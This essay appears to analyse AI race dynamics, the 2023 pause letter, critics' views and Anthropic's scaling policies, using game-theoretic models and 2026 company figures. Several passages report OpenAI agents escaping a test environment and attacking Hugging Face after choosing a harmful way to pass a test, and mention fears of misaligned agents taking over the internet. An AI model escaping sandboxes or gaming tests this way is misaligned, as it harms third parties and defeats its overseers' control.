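The rival still believes the risk is real, so the penalty deters it from releasing its model. The sceptic knows this and releases its own, expecting to gain $2bn. The penalty restrained both developers when both were worried, but now it restrains only the rival, which expects to lose $20bn.

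More generally, a developer in this example holds whatever its rival does if

*F* + *pD* > 20,

where *F* is the expected penalty in billions of dollars, *p* is the developer's own estimate of the chance of disaster, and *D* is the $500bn the disaster would cost it. With *p* at 1%, the penalty must exceed $15bn. With *p* at zero, it must exceed $20bn. A developer that puts the chance above 4% holds without any penalty. Fear of disaster and fear of punishment can therefore substitute for each other, but a regulator cannot observe what a company really believes, so it has to set the penalty high enough for the most sceptical developer. Beliefs also decide the outcome in models of rivalry between states, such as the one Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out.

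Developers' public statements about risk are weak evidence about *p*. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. That is well above 4%, but it is an estimate for AI as a whole. The decision to release one model depends on how much that model adds to the danger. A chief executive can believe that AI is very dangerous and also that his company's next model adds almost nothing to the danger, or even makes the world safer.

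### When the same choice comes round again

Developers face this choice several times a year, and repetition can make holding worthwhile without any government. Suppose each developer holds for as long as the other does, but releases every time once the other has broken ranks. The first to break ranks gains $15bn once, then loses $10bn in each later round. If it values each round at a fraction *δ* of the one before, breaking ranks does not pay as long as

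10*δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 15, which gives *δ* ≥ 0.6.

A developer that discounts the next round by more than 40% releases anyway, so restraint depends on patience. In a December 2026 memo described by Constantin, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's most important measure and that they should plan around six months rather than two years. The memo gives no discount rate, and OpenAI still intends to make some long-term bets.

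The threat of retaliation also fails if a developer expects the race to end with a winner. A company that thinks the next few rounds will settle the contest has little reason to fear what its rivals do afterwards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

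### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the best-known model of a race with a single winner. Developers in this model choose how much safety to give up for speed, whereas those in the example above could only hold or release.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team values a rival's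 success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the cut brings an expected gain of *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance at

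*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. In a larger field each team is less likely to win anyway, so it expects to pay less often for its own carelessness, while a small gain in speed helps it as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for *e* = 1 and *μ* = 3.

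| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 54% |

In this model, knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners will help them win. When capabilities are public, the leading team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and *e* is the enmity between teams. Against a bitter rival (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster, while a lead of a full point allows complete safety. When teams know only their own capability, the danger is lower because the weak teams take the risks and they seldom win.

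Both findings have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer because a weak team is less likely to win. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When enmity is low and capability matters little, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own. Reducing enmity always makes the race safer. In the five-team race with public capabilities, halving it lowers the risk from 54% to 33%.

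In 2026 AI developers know roughly how capable their rivals' models are, because benchmarking firms publish scores within days of a release. A deployment moratorium would end that for the strongest models, because outsiders could no longer test them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this might make developers less inclined to cut corners on safety, provided that examiners kept their results from rivals. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach. Companies would also still learn about their rivals' progress from rumours and departing staff.

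These percentages follow from the chosen values of *e* and *μ* and are not forecasts. The model also assumes the race has one winner and every precaution slows a team down. Real developers sell to the same market for years, and the company in second place can earn a great deal. Their accounts give a better idea of what waiting would cost.

### The pressure in 2026

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) compared the two largest specialist developers but warned that they have calculated revenue differently.

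| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10bn | about $17bn |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% |
| Share offering | planned for 2027 | November 2026 |

A short delay is expensive at these growth rates. If holding back a model cost Anthropic one quarter's growth at the latest rate, the company would forgo about $8bn in the following quarter alone. This is a rough upper estimate, since sales of existing models might keep growing.

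Customers can leave quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's $16.28bn revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. The market lead has also changed within months. Anthropic's revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter, and OpenAI regained momentum in the third with new models and lower prices.

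*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50bn, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. The Journal's sources blamed the shortfall, roughly $12bn a year, largely on the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. If a weak release costs that much, a developer that releases nothing while its rivals improve could plausibly lose as much or more. But GPT-6.2 did better on benchmarks than its predecessor, so a stronger model does not guarantee the gain that makes releasing attractive in the worked example.

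A developer owes its compute bills whether or not it releases anything. The Information gave an early figure in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, which Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite as an upper estimate for the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic's prospectus later gave firmer numbers, but readers total them differently. Kahn counts at least $475bn of cloud computing, and up to $750bn including chip leases. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven contracts worth $630bn, of which Anthropic cannot cancel 70%. That 70%, or $441bn, equals about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to pay what it owes.

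A deployment moratorium would leave most of this spending in place. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7bn on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026, and $2.4bn on serving customers. Under a moratorium it could keep training models, so the larger bill would continue while the finished but unreleased models earned nothing.

Share offerings give more people a financial stake in AI developers. Anthropic's offering in November was the largest in history. Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81.3bn. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened 34% higher. SpaceX, which also has an AI division, had raised $75bn in June. Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a memo to expect more scrutiny of the company's business figures once it is public. OpenAI expects to use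 $45bn of cash in 2026. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so a hold on releases would worry many people who own no shares in Anthropic or SpaceX.

Developers release new models so often that one that waits soon falls behind. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. By then Anthropic had gone from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2. Smaller updates sometimes follow within a week. A three-month safety review would therefore put a developer about one flagship model behind its rivals.

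Anthropic could survive holding back a model for several months, so Rosenbacke and colleagues overstate the case, at least for Anthropic, when they conclude that investors have bet on speed and won't let the companies slow down. Its founders hold a special share that, in Mowshowitz's reading, lets them largely run the company indefinitely, so outside shareholders could not vote to force a release. Anthropic also had $122bn in cash and short-term investments before the offering, by Tully's count, and its operations were bringing in cash. OpenAI is much less able to wait, because it is losing money and struggling to complete a $20bn funding round. A developer may also win back customers it loses during a hold, since those who leave quickly can return quickly when the model comes out. A short hold therefore does much less harm than a long one, as long as the developer can still pay its bills.

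### The "race to the top"

In both the worked example and the Oxford model, caution puts a developer at a disadvantage. Anthropic's founders have long argued that caution can also attract staff and customers, and that rivals then have to copy it, which they call a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that a company can best improve its rivals' practices when it leads, although leading speeds up the whole field.

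In the worked example, a reward for holding has the same effect as a penalty for releasing. If staff and customers valued restraint at more than $15bn per model, each developer would hold regardless of what its rival did. So the argument depends on how large the reward is.

For staff, the main evidence is Amodei's experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion. He names no practice that spread this way and gives no count. But AI researchers clearly care about safety. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for slower development, and Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a researcher who resigned from Anthropic because he thought the developers were "gambling with our lives". A company that depends on such people has a reason to be careful. Yet the petition also said that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", so even these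 employees did not expect their employers to gain by waiting.

Anthropic's sales are weak support for the claim about customers, because they show only that a reputation for safety is compatible with commercial success. Tully reports that the number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. When the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz attributed this mainly to the practical quality of its models compared with OpenAI's. He saw similar priorities in the prospectus, which he thinks plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If Anthropic had expected investors to reward that willingness, it would have advertised it.

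Refusing business on principle has had a mixed effect. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court. Nolan reports that the company warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. Even so, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. The refusal evidently did not ruin the company, but it restricted how customers could use a model and did not withhold a better one from the market.

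The clearest case of one developer following another concerns embedded evaluators. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them permanently, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same first step. Competition for staff may have played a part, but OpenAI was also recovering from the Hugging Face incident and had reasons of its own. Letting examiners in is also a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a finished model. Mowshowitz finds the same distinction in Anthropic's prospectus, under which the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

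## The 2023 call for a six-month pause and why developers rejected it

The best-known appeal for AI developers to slow down is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under the proposal, they could still sell and improve their existing models.

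The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outsiders would audit compliance. The protocols had to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Brookings knew of no US federal or state body with clear legal authority to halt the training of large models, and expected an immediate court challenge to any attempt. It also thought there was a good but untested argument that the First Amendment, which protects free speech and access to information, gives companies a right to train models on lawfully obtained data.

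The Future of Life Institute named GPT-4 as the limit but did not define "more powerful". Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) suggested training compute as a proxy but proposed no number.

*Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) listed some of the first signatories. Besides Musk and Wozniak, they included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The number of signatories later reached 31,810. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

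### What developers did in the following six months

No leading developer announced a pause. According to Gizmodo (2023), by October Amazon had promised to invest up to $4bn in Anthropic, and OpenAI had announced that its model would soon handle images and speech. Meta was reportedly preparing a model to match OpenAI's best. Musk founded a new developer, xAI, four months after signing the letter.

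Most of this would have been allowed during the pause, which left companies free to invest and to build products on existing models. The pause applied only to training models stronger than GPT-4, and no outsider could check whether a company was doing that. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. The leading developer may therefore have complied with the institute's request during part of the six months without agreeing to it.

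Altman also said that OpenAI had waited more than six months between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it, partly to study its safety, as Business Today (2023) reported. This voluntary hold on deployment was as long as the pause the institute wanted, but OpenAI chose its length and could have ended it whenever a rival came close. OpenAI also had more time then than in autumn 2026, when its flagship models came out two months apart and the same wait would have lasted about three product generations.

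The letter had more influence on public debate. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and noted that the White House had since obtained voluntary safety commitments from developers. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the letter, since ChatGPT was also alarming people that spring. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, thought the letter had hurt its own cause. He said its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

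By September 2023 the institute's leaders were describing something closer to a deployment moratorium. Its president, Max Tegmark, said work on more powerful models should stop until they could meet agreed safety standards, The Decoder reported. Anthony Aguirre told Axios that China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments could slow releases if they wanted to.

### The extinction statement

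Two months after the letter, many of the people who had declined to sign it signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

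They had acknowledged the risk without agreeing to any restriction. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Fortune (2023) that a longer text might have obscured the main message and given people small details to object to. Fortune's columnist David Meyer suspected that the brevity attracted company heads because they could draw attention to the power of their technology without limiting their own options. Both explanations are plausible, and the statement can't settle which is right because it contains no demands.

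Hassabis later said he signed to counter the idea that there was no risk, and that he would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. Nobody from Meta signed, and neither did Musk, though two of xAI's other co-founders did.

The statement makes it harder to attribute the rejection of the pause only to disbelief in the danger. Some prominent critics did think the danger was imaginary, but others accepted it and expected a pause to fail, and some apparently avoided the subject.

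### Critics who did not believe in the danger

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained their objections to the pause in an online discussion in April 2023. In the transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun argued that fluent language makes models seem more intelligent than they are. He said a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a language model trains on text that would take a person 22,000 years to read and still understands the world only superficially. He expected machines to surpass people in every domain within a few decades. But he thought it premature to discuss the safety of such machines before anyone had a plausible design for one, and compared it to designing seatbelts before cars existed.

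LeCun also argued that AI would not try to dominate people. He said that humans want to dominate because they are a social species, and that engineers can give AI systems objectives that make them submissive. Ng said an AI escape would remain implausible for decades or longer. He saw little use in a six-month pause if human-level AI was 50 years away.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 weakened two of these arguments. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment without outsmarting humanity, which Ng had thought an escape would require. They also did harm by choosing a bad way to pass a test, and showed none of the desire to dominate that LeCun considered necessary for harm. But the damage was limited, so the incident does not refute the view that extinction is very unlikely.

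According to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes for the rogue agents. That explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried to. In October, LeCun told a meeting in Seoul that current AI only reproduces human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, the Korean news site iNews24 reported. The exception for software development is important because the agents broke into Hugging Face by exploiting software, and developers now use similar agents to help build their next models.

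LeCun is less hostile to a deployment moratorium than to the pause he criticised. In 2023 he objected to restrictions on research but said governments should regulate AI products that endanger the public, as they regulate medicines and aircraft. He would stop the release of a product once a small trial had revealed real harm. Supporters of a moratorium want the developer to show that the model is safe before release. Both sides could accept pre-release review, but they disagree about what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive.

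Other academics thought the institute was worrying about the wrong dangers. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the real risks were concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the environment and the supply of information. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was more concerned that models connected to the internet would make mistakes that cost people money or injured them. Neither objection is a reason for developers to release stronger models sooner, and Narayanan's also supports testing models before release.

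### Developers who expected a pause to fail

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, acknowledged that AI might destroy humanity. When an interviewer asked why he didn't email his engineers to tell them to pause, he asked what that would achieve if other companies carried on. He saw no effective way to pause without governments (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development*). Hassabis gave similar reasons for refusing to sign, saying that a pause would need the whole world, including China, to take part and someone to monitor it.

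This is a good reason not to pause alone, but the institute had asked for a joint pause, with governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act. In its FAQs, the institute also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that the laboratories might welcome a pause that relieved them all of competitive pressure. The first argument is reasonable for countries well behind the leader, but it would not have reassured a company whose rival was a few months behind. The second depends on verification, and the institute had no worked-out method for that.

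If Pichai's objection was sincere, he should have supported a government rule. He did support regulation, though not a moratorium, and wanted more time to think about it. Ng rejected government action as well, and considered a government pause even worse than a voluntary one. He argued that legislators should not slow a technology they do not understand.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gives a different reason. He says that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment, meaning how reliably they pursue what people intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year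 or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

He is probably right about that kind of research. Some participants in the 2023 debate also thought a pause would be most useful just before models became dangerous, although nobody could be sure they would recognise that moment. But the institute also wanted time to build things like regulatory agencies, auditing and liability rules, none of which required a stronger model than GPT-4. Amodei now wants embedded evaluators and common safety standards, and developers could have started on both in 2023.

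His other reason is that careful developers should be at the front. Amodei argues that if Anthropic did not build powerful AI, humanity would lose its benefits or authoritarian states would control it. He also expects a successful and careful company to start a "race to the top". This argument gives a responsible developer a reason to stay in the race, but it also gives anyone who thinks the existing developers are careless a reason to start a new company. Musk helped found OpenAI, former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, and Musk then founded xAI. In most versions of the Oxford race model, more competitors mean less safety. To make AI development safer overall, each new company would therefore have to improve its rivals' behaviour enough to offset the competition it adds, and nobody has measured whether any of them has.

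### People who avoided the argument

Money and careers can also keep people from taking the argument seriously or discussing it in public. Fortune reported in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, held back from criticising any company while he worked at Google. He began warning about AI publicly after he resigned that spring.

In an essay later that year, Connor Leahy and a co-writer, Gabe, made the broader accusation that many heads of AI companies say privately that development should stop in a saner world, but keep quiet in public because saying so would hurt them in the race. They named no one who had said this to them, so readers cannot check the claim.

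One reader of the essay pointed to a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. A senator reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world", without mentioning extinction. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. He was evidently willing to acknowledge the risk in public, but he was less direct when a legislator might have asked what he intended to do about it.

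People outside the leading laboratories have interests as well. Ng and LeCun run AI businesses, and Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang dismisses the danger, sells chips to nearly every developer. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, distrusts employees who resign and issue warnings. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that they know they will attract attention and that they claim to be giving up money when they already have their stock options. Anyone can accuse an opponent of bad motives, but that doesn't settle how dangerous the next model is.

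Each of these attitudes needs a different remedy. Sceptics might change their minds after better evidence or a serious accident. Developers who fear that others will carry on need a rule that binds their rivals too. For those who stay silent, legal protection for whistleblowers could make it safer to speak openly, and a duty to disclose risks could make it harder to avoid doing so.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

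Some critics think the warnings serve the companies that issue them, because talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful and can lead to rules that large companies can afford but small ones cannot. Economists use the term regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Narayanan suspected in March 2023 that the institute's letter would help the companies it was meant to restrain. Two months later, Altman asked Congress to require AI developers to get a license before releasing certain products.

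By 2026, suspicion about the motives behind such warnings had spread. Ng called the extinction warnings science fiction and a publicity campaign meant to influence regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and attributed the calls for a slowdown to ulterior motives (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

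David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, has made the charge most persistently. In August he said that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait for approval while China adopted no such constraints (Fortune, 2026). When Amodei and Altman called for slower development in September, Sacks challenged them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

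Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has the same suspicion, but he wants the government to regulate the companies and not let them write the rules, whereas Sacks wants no new agency. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to business, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. He also thinks all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, because rivals would have to adopt practices that it already follows.

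Karpf's best argument is about who would pay evaluators embedded at Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. If the company's funders match that salary, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking. If the evaluators earn a fifth of it, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He notes that bank supervisors work in a similar way but have the force of the state behind them. His objection is serious for a voluntary scheme but much weaker if a public body appoints and pays the evaluators.

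Amodei has replied that critics should complain that AI companies have not yet delivered the benefits they promised, "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing". That doesn't answer the charge. How much a company would lose under its own proposal is better evidence. Signatories of the extinction statement gave up almost nothing by signing it. OpenAI lost computing time and delayed its models when it halted some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, although it was recovering from its own accident.

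The 2023 call for a pause is hard to explain as a plot by the market leader, because OpenAI would have had to stop while everyone else caught up with GPT-4. Two prominent signatories, Musk and Mostaque, also had or would soon have companies that could benefit. A deployment moratorium would affect the leader both ways, since it would keep its best-selling product but could no longer stay ahead by improving it. Regulatory capture is more likely in the details, such as which tests count and who is qualified to run them, which is a reason to keep developers from drafting those details whether or not their warnings are sincere.

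### "Infeasible" as a self-fulfilling claim

Leahy and Gabe were especially critical of people who work on AI safety. They argued that too many of these people think it would be best to stop the development of human-level AI but consider that politically impossible, and publicly support something milder for fear of looking extreme. Politicians then hear that hardly any experts want to stop, they said, so a proposal that many experts privately favour looks like a fringe view. Leahy and Gabe's example was the responsible scaling policy, a developer's promise to make its safeguards keep up with its models. They complained that supporters presented these policies as a sensible middle way, which made a moratorium look extreme.

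Suppose 100 experts all favour a pause. A few will say so whatever happens, and each of the others will do so only after ten people have spoken. If nine speak first, nobody joins them, and a minister concludes that 9% of experts want a pause. If ten speak first, the other ninety follow and the minister sees a consensus, even though the experts' beliefs are the same in both cases.

Readers of the essay raised several objections. Some experts may stay silent because they disagree, and a norm that treats silence as dishonesty would label ordinary disagreement as lying. Supporting a second-best policy is also not dishonest in itself. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if that is more likely to pass. Another reader, who had campaigned for animals, said that most social movements succeed partly by compromising and working with people's existing views.

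The charge also covers only part of the problem. Even if every expert endorsed a pause, governments would still need a way to verify it and to deal with countries that refused. But people could start working on those problems sooner if they stopped treating the goal as hopeless. Experts who support a milder measure can avoid the trap by also saying what they would prefer and what obstacles it faces.

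Events in September 2026 fit this explanation fairly well. The heads of Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other. Perhaps each found it easier to speak once another had done so. But they had also all seen the same accident that summer and the same acceleration in AI research, so they may have reached the conclusion separately and chosen the same day to announce it.

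### How far the resistance had shifted by late 2026

Company heads who had rejected a pause in 2023 now said AI was improving too fast. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. Even so, he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The change was considerable, but it fell well short of the pause the Future of Life Institute had asked for.

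Employees also spoke more openly. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September over the existential threat from AI, and his departure drew attention to fears that many of his colleagues shared.

Meta, which had been absent from the extinction statement, also seemed to be shifting its position. Euronews' *Le patron de l’IA de Meta alerte* (2026) reported in November that the company's head of AI had warned against handing society over to machines. Public support for restrictions had also grown. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific consensus that it could be done safely. It had gathered 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter.

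The people who had never believed in the danger had changed their views much less. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Amodei was "deluded", and in Seoul he again opposed slowing down. Ng repeated what he had told a Senate forum in 2023. Jordan still regarded superintelligence as a subject for science fiction, and thought its dominance of public debate was harming young people and technological progress.

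President Trump said in September that he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). His opinion matters more than the others' because the developers who now want to slow down together say they need the government's help.

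## Anthropic's promise to stop if safety fell behind

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before a six-month pause starting on the day of the 2023 letter would have ended. In the policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described the policy as unilateral and this commitment as perhaps its most notable aspect.

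### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covered models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little real risk. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could gather resources and copy itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

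Each level required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, mainly protection of the weights against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone used the model. For level 3, these included a test in which experts tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. Missing deployment measures would delay use but not training, so this requirement was a deployment moratorium for one company. It was stricter than most versions because it also covered internal use.

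Anthropic could not know exactly when a model in training would become dangerous, so it built in a safety margin. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It aimed to set the tests' threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the threshold at one test would then be at about two thirds of the dangerous level by the next, still below it. If a model reached the threshold before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

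Anthropic did not treat rivals' behaviour as an excuse to break its promise. When it measured how much risk a model added, it refused to count other companies' language models as part of the existing danger, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". But in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments.

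But Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy. Changes needed only the approval of the company's board, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps govern Anthropic.

### Looser terms in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It was stricter than before in one respect, since Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. But a halt became less likely. If the level 3 safeguards were late, executives could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights only if those measures failed, which it expected to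 happen rarely.

The company also doubled the time between routine tests to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. On its page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and, in one area, did not design the tests to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

A footnote reversed the position on rivals. Under it, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered them, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

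In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. In May, it stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and it activated level 3 safeguards for the first time that same month. Anthropic published each change with a technical reason, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with the public commitment to stop if safety fell behind.

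But the thresholds were becoming hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, a capability that would have triggered new duties. It added that ruling out that capability was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy.

### The end of the promise to stop alone

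Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its level 3 protections in the first group. It moved the stronger safeguards for future models into the second and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its main reason was competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

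Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the announcement. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that stronger models were available before the trials ended. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. In a report, the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could technically have kept its promise by defining the later levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose.

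These difficulties are real, but Anthropic had foreseen competition in 2023 and had refused to treat rivals' models as a justification for its own. The promise lasted only while Anthropic could afford the safeguards. By its own account, it had put the level 3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but the next ones looked very expensive or impossible.

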